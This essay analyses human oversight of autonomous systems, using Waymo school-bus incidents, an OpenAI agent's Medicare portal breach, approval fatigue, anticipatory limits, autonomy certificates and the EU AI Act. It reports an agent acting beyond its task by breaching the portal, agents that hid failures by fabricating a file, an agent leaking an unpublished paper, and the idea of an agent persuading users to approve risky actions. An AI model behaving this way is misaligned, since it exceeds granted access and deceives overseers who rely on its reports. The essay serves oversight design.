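Better recognition would be the best of these fixes if it worked every time, because the car would no longer need to ask. A second assistant would catch some mistakes, but not those caused by a picture so poor that it would mislead anyone. Suppose an assistant wrongly answers "No" once in 100 cases. If half of those mistakes come from such pictures, two assistants would both be wrong about once in 200 cases, compared with once in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent.

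The agent-only approach has a mixed record with school buses. Waymo had corrected the fault in its software two months before the January incident, but the car still passed a school bus, this time after asking a person. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to review whether the correction was adequate in November 2026, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the correction. But nobody has published how many of the later incidents involved an assistant, so outsiders can't tell how many the system-level fixes would have prevented.

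Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If so, further improvements to the cars may have solved most of the problem. The NTSB is still investigating, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one of the cases, from March 25. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

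The recommendations also depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. An analyst who included them might recommend moving the bus stop to a quieter street, which would protect the children from human drivers as well as automated ones.

The main cost of STPA is skilled labour. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explores having language models do some of the work, then applies STPA to the software that does it. This revealed new hazards, such as a safety report being emailed with unresolved errors. A more basic objection is that STPA lists what could go wrong without estimating how likely each problem is. A company could spend its money on the wrong problems, so it also needs tests and operating data.

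### A breach that nobody reported for months

In the school bus case, both a person and the car made mistakes. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

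Preventing the breach itself starts with changing the agent, since an agent that respected the limits of its task would not have entered the portal. But better aims in the agent could not have shortened the silence afterwards. The control structure lacked feedback from OpenAI to the organisation its agent had harmed. A rule with a reporting deadline would supply it, much as European data-protection law generally gives companies 72 hours after they learn of a breach to tell the regulator. One drawback is that early reports are often incomplete. A deadline that starts when the company learns of a breach also doesn't speed up detection, so the company would need to monitor its agents well enough to notice one.

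### Testing the agent with its overseers

Feng and colleagues propose a test of autonomy that can take five rounds, although evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but not how good that help is when the person giving it is tired or has other requests waiting.

A system-level test would give real overseers a mix of good and bad requests at the start and end of a shift, and under normal and extreme workloads. Fatigue is a realistic concern. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, while Tesla's typically do 7.5 hours of active work. May Mobility's assistants fill in a questionnaire before each shift about whether they are well rested and sober, and site managers also assess them. These checks may catch people who arrive exhausted, but would miss exhaustion that develops late in a long shift.

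Waymo already trains its assistants with recordings of real events, so it could use recordings for testing too. It could replay the requests from the San Francisco blackout as fast as they arrived and measure how the error rate changed as the queue grew.

Such a test need not be large. Suppose fresh assistants catch 95 percent of errors and tired ones catch only 90 percent. Waymo would need about 430 test errors in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At a minute each, all 860 would take about 14 hours of staff time, plus the time for the harmless requests mixed in with them.

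People may try harder when they know someone is testing them, so a company could hide planted errors among ordinary requests, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. But planting errors makes them more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. The measured catch rate would therefore be accurate only if the company kept planting errors. It could do that permanently, and its overseers would probably be more alert as a result.

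### Designing the work for the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies for approval fatigue and the other problems they describe. Several would help the clerk who has to approve 200 invoices a day:

| What goes wrong | Remedy | For the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's advice sways her | She records her own view first | She marks a large invoice "pay" or "query" before seeing what the agent recommends |
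| She has too much to read | Automatic checks and batches | Software rejects invoices with no matching order and groups the rest by supplier |
| She stops paying attention | Planted errors | The company adds a few fake invoices, and gives her a break or training if she misses them |
| The agent's summary is misleading | Audits of the raw records | A colleague compares some summaries with what the agent actually did |
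| She forgets how to do the job | Practice without the agent | She processes some invoices alone every month |
| She gains by approving | Different incentives | The company stops paying her by the number she approves |

They recommend combining several remedies, partly because some, such as planted errors and scheduled breaks, still work when the overseer's judgement is failing.

These remedies have drawbacks. A company that times its clerk's reviews is surveilling her, and could use the data to discipline her. If she knows she is being timed, she may leave each invoice open longer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that discourage them from relying too heavily on AI.

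Extra checks slow people down too. If a new check adds 10 seconds to a 30-second remote assistance session, the load on the team rises by a third. That would have lengthened the queue during the San Francisco blackout. Slow checks therefore make sense only for decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as paying a new supplier or driving past a school bus.

Some people object that better-aligned agents will make all of this unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that alignment can do this, which is reasonable for today's agents. But an overseer becomes less useful as a machine improves, so the clerk's time is probably better spent on a few unusual payments than on 200 ordinary ones.

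### Setting limits in advance

An agent that acts all day would be of little use if someone had to approve everything it did. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that people do much of the overseeing before the agent starts. The person it works for writes what they call a normative agenda, which contains four things:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which take priority
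- what it may and may not do
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case
- the conditions under which it must stop and ask

Technical barriers, such as blocked access to certain files, help enforce the agenda. Afterwards, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

In their main example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles her mail and calendar. Each time it declines a meeting, the refusal is reasonable because the slot is taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students, which she would never have wanted. She would not have seen the pattern by approving each refusal individually. She could add a rule that the agent must ask her before it declines a second student in one week.

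This fits agents better than constant approval does, and it takes less of her time once the agenda is written. The weakness is that she discovers what she left out only after the agent has acted. A week of missed meetings is easy to fix, but in the same example the agent also forwards an unpublished paper to several people, each time for a sensible local reason, and that leak can't be undone. Limits set in advance should therefore be strictest on actions that nobody can undo, even if the agent then interrupts her more often.

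Baum and colleagues present their proposal as an addition to live oversight, since the agenda specifies when the agent must call in a person. Somebody must still be able to respond when the agent calls. Waymo's rule about dark traffic lights also set a condition in advance for asking a person, and it failed when hundreds of cars met that condition at once.

### What companies would publish

If people are part of the system, a company that describes only its software has left out part of the product. A robotaxi company could publish how often a car would have stayed stuck without help, how many assistants were on duty at the busiest hour, how long the slowest requests waited, and how often the assistants' answers were wrong. Gathering these figures would take little work. Waymo told Markey it already tracks requests by city and time of day.

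Official documents can leave out basic numbers too. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, so readers know that most came after the software fix but not how many incidents there were.

When the companies withheld their intervention rates from Markey, some argued that the figures were trade secrets or hard to compare. A regulator could address both objections by defining one measure and publishing the results six months late. A harder problem is that a company could improve its published rate by having its cars ask for help less often, even when they should. A car that had guessed about the school bus instead of asking would have looked more autonomous. Intervention rates should therefore appear beside crashes, citations and stoppages, so readers can see whether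 a falling rate came with worse driving.

AI companies could publish similar figures for their agents, such as how often users turn on automatic approval for all actions. Anthropic has already done so for its programming agent, which suggests that companies don't always have a commercial need to keep these figures secret.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, a working agent and a written argument that it operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a certificate for that level. The certificate would cover only a particular model, set of tools and working environment. A developer that gave the agent a new tool that could change a database, for example, would have to renew the certificate.

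Certificates could also help people who combine agents from different companies. A team of only level 1 agents would stall, because they would all be waiting for instructions. But developers change their agents often, so frequent renewals could be expensive. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for small changes, though somebody would have to judge which changes are small.

A more serious limitation is that the certificate doesn't cover how well the user performs her role. If she approves everything without reading it, an agent certified at level 4 in effect works at level 5.

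Something similar already exists for robotaxis. In 2025, the standards organisation TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance. Waymo says the auditors spent several days at one of its centres, checked its training, and confirmed that its practices matched an industry standard and that assistants do not drive the cars. In January 2026, an assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus. One mistake doesn't discredit the audit, but confirming that a person only gives advice doesn't measure how often the advice is right. A useful certificate would need to include results from tests with real overseers.

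### What the law already asks

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a system-level requirement. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

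Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, for uses such as hiring, December 2027 at the latest.

Article 14 requires much of what a system-level approach would, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company could train its staff, install a stop button and comply on paper without finding out whether anyone presses the button at the right time. The article also leaves open how to oversee an agent that takes dozens of small actions an hour. Baum and colleagues think limits set in advance are arguably consistent with the article. That seems sensible, provided someone also inspects the results.

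American rules on remote assistance are thinner. Markey's office found no federal standards for it and urged policymakers to set safety benchmarks before companies expand further. Some narrower rules do exist. Zoox told Markey that it trains its remote staff to meet a California Department of Motor Vehicles regulation, and that its federal exemption for operating robotaxis allows remote guidance if the company meets training and reporting requirements. Ordinary traffic law applies after a violation. Austin's school district issued Waymo numerous $300 tickets, according to Bot Mutiny, but fines of that size are unlikely to change how a large company staffs a control room.

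### What would stay the same

Developers would still have to train and test a model's own aims and honesty. Every remedy above relies on information about what the agent did, much of which comes from the agent itself. If its summaries are false, the clerk approves the wrong payments, the audit covers the wrong cases and the research leader revises the wrong rule.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures from their users, for example by fabricating a file they were supposed to find. They suggest giving an agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it admits that it can't. This tests only the agent, and a developer should run it whichever target they have chosen. Feng and colleagues ask how a misaligned agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. To detect this, a developer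 would have to examine both the model and the user's working conditions.

System-level work can make these tests more useful by showing where honesty matters most. An agent does less harm by exaggerating the elegance of its code than by omitting a failed safety check from its report. A map of the control structure shows which of an agent's statements people and other machines act on, so developers know which to test hardest.

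### Would this let developers blame users?

Blaming the whole system can easily turn into blaming the person using it. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) blamed human error in its headline, although the NTSB had not determined a cause. The assistant in Michigan was becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The same analysis can also protect her if it covers who could have changed each cause. She could have looked more carefully, but Waymo chose the wording of the question, decided that one answer was enough, and measured how fast she worked. Only retraining her would leave those conditions in place for the next assistant. Waymo says it instantly decertifies assistants who make mistakes until they have had more training. According to Interiano, investigators at Aurora look into how an error happened and may change the tools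 or procedures instead.

Baum and colleagues' proposal carries some of the same risk. They argue that the person an agent works for must answer for what it does, even if she wasn't at fault, because she could have taken precautions beforehand. Answering for it means owing an explanation, which is milder than deserving punishment. Still, the head of a research group can write a clear rule against sharing manuscripts and have no way to make the agent's software follow it. Baum and colleagues do distinguish a badly written rule from one the agent disobeyed. In the second case, the developer should have to answer, since only the developer could have fixed the problem.

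A rule about evidence would make it harder for developers to shift blame to users. A developer that counts a user's approval as a safeguard should have to show how often users with the same interface and workload catch the errors it relies on them to catch. Without such evidence, regulators and customers should assess the product as though nobody were checking its output.
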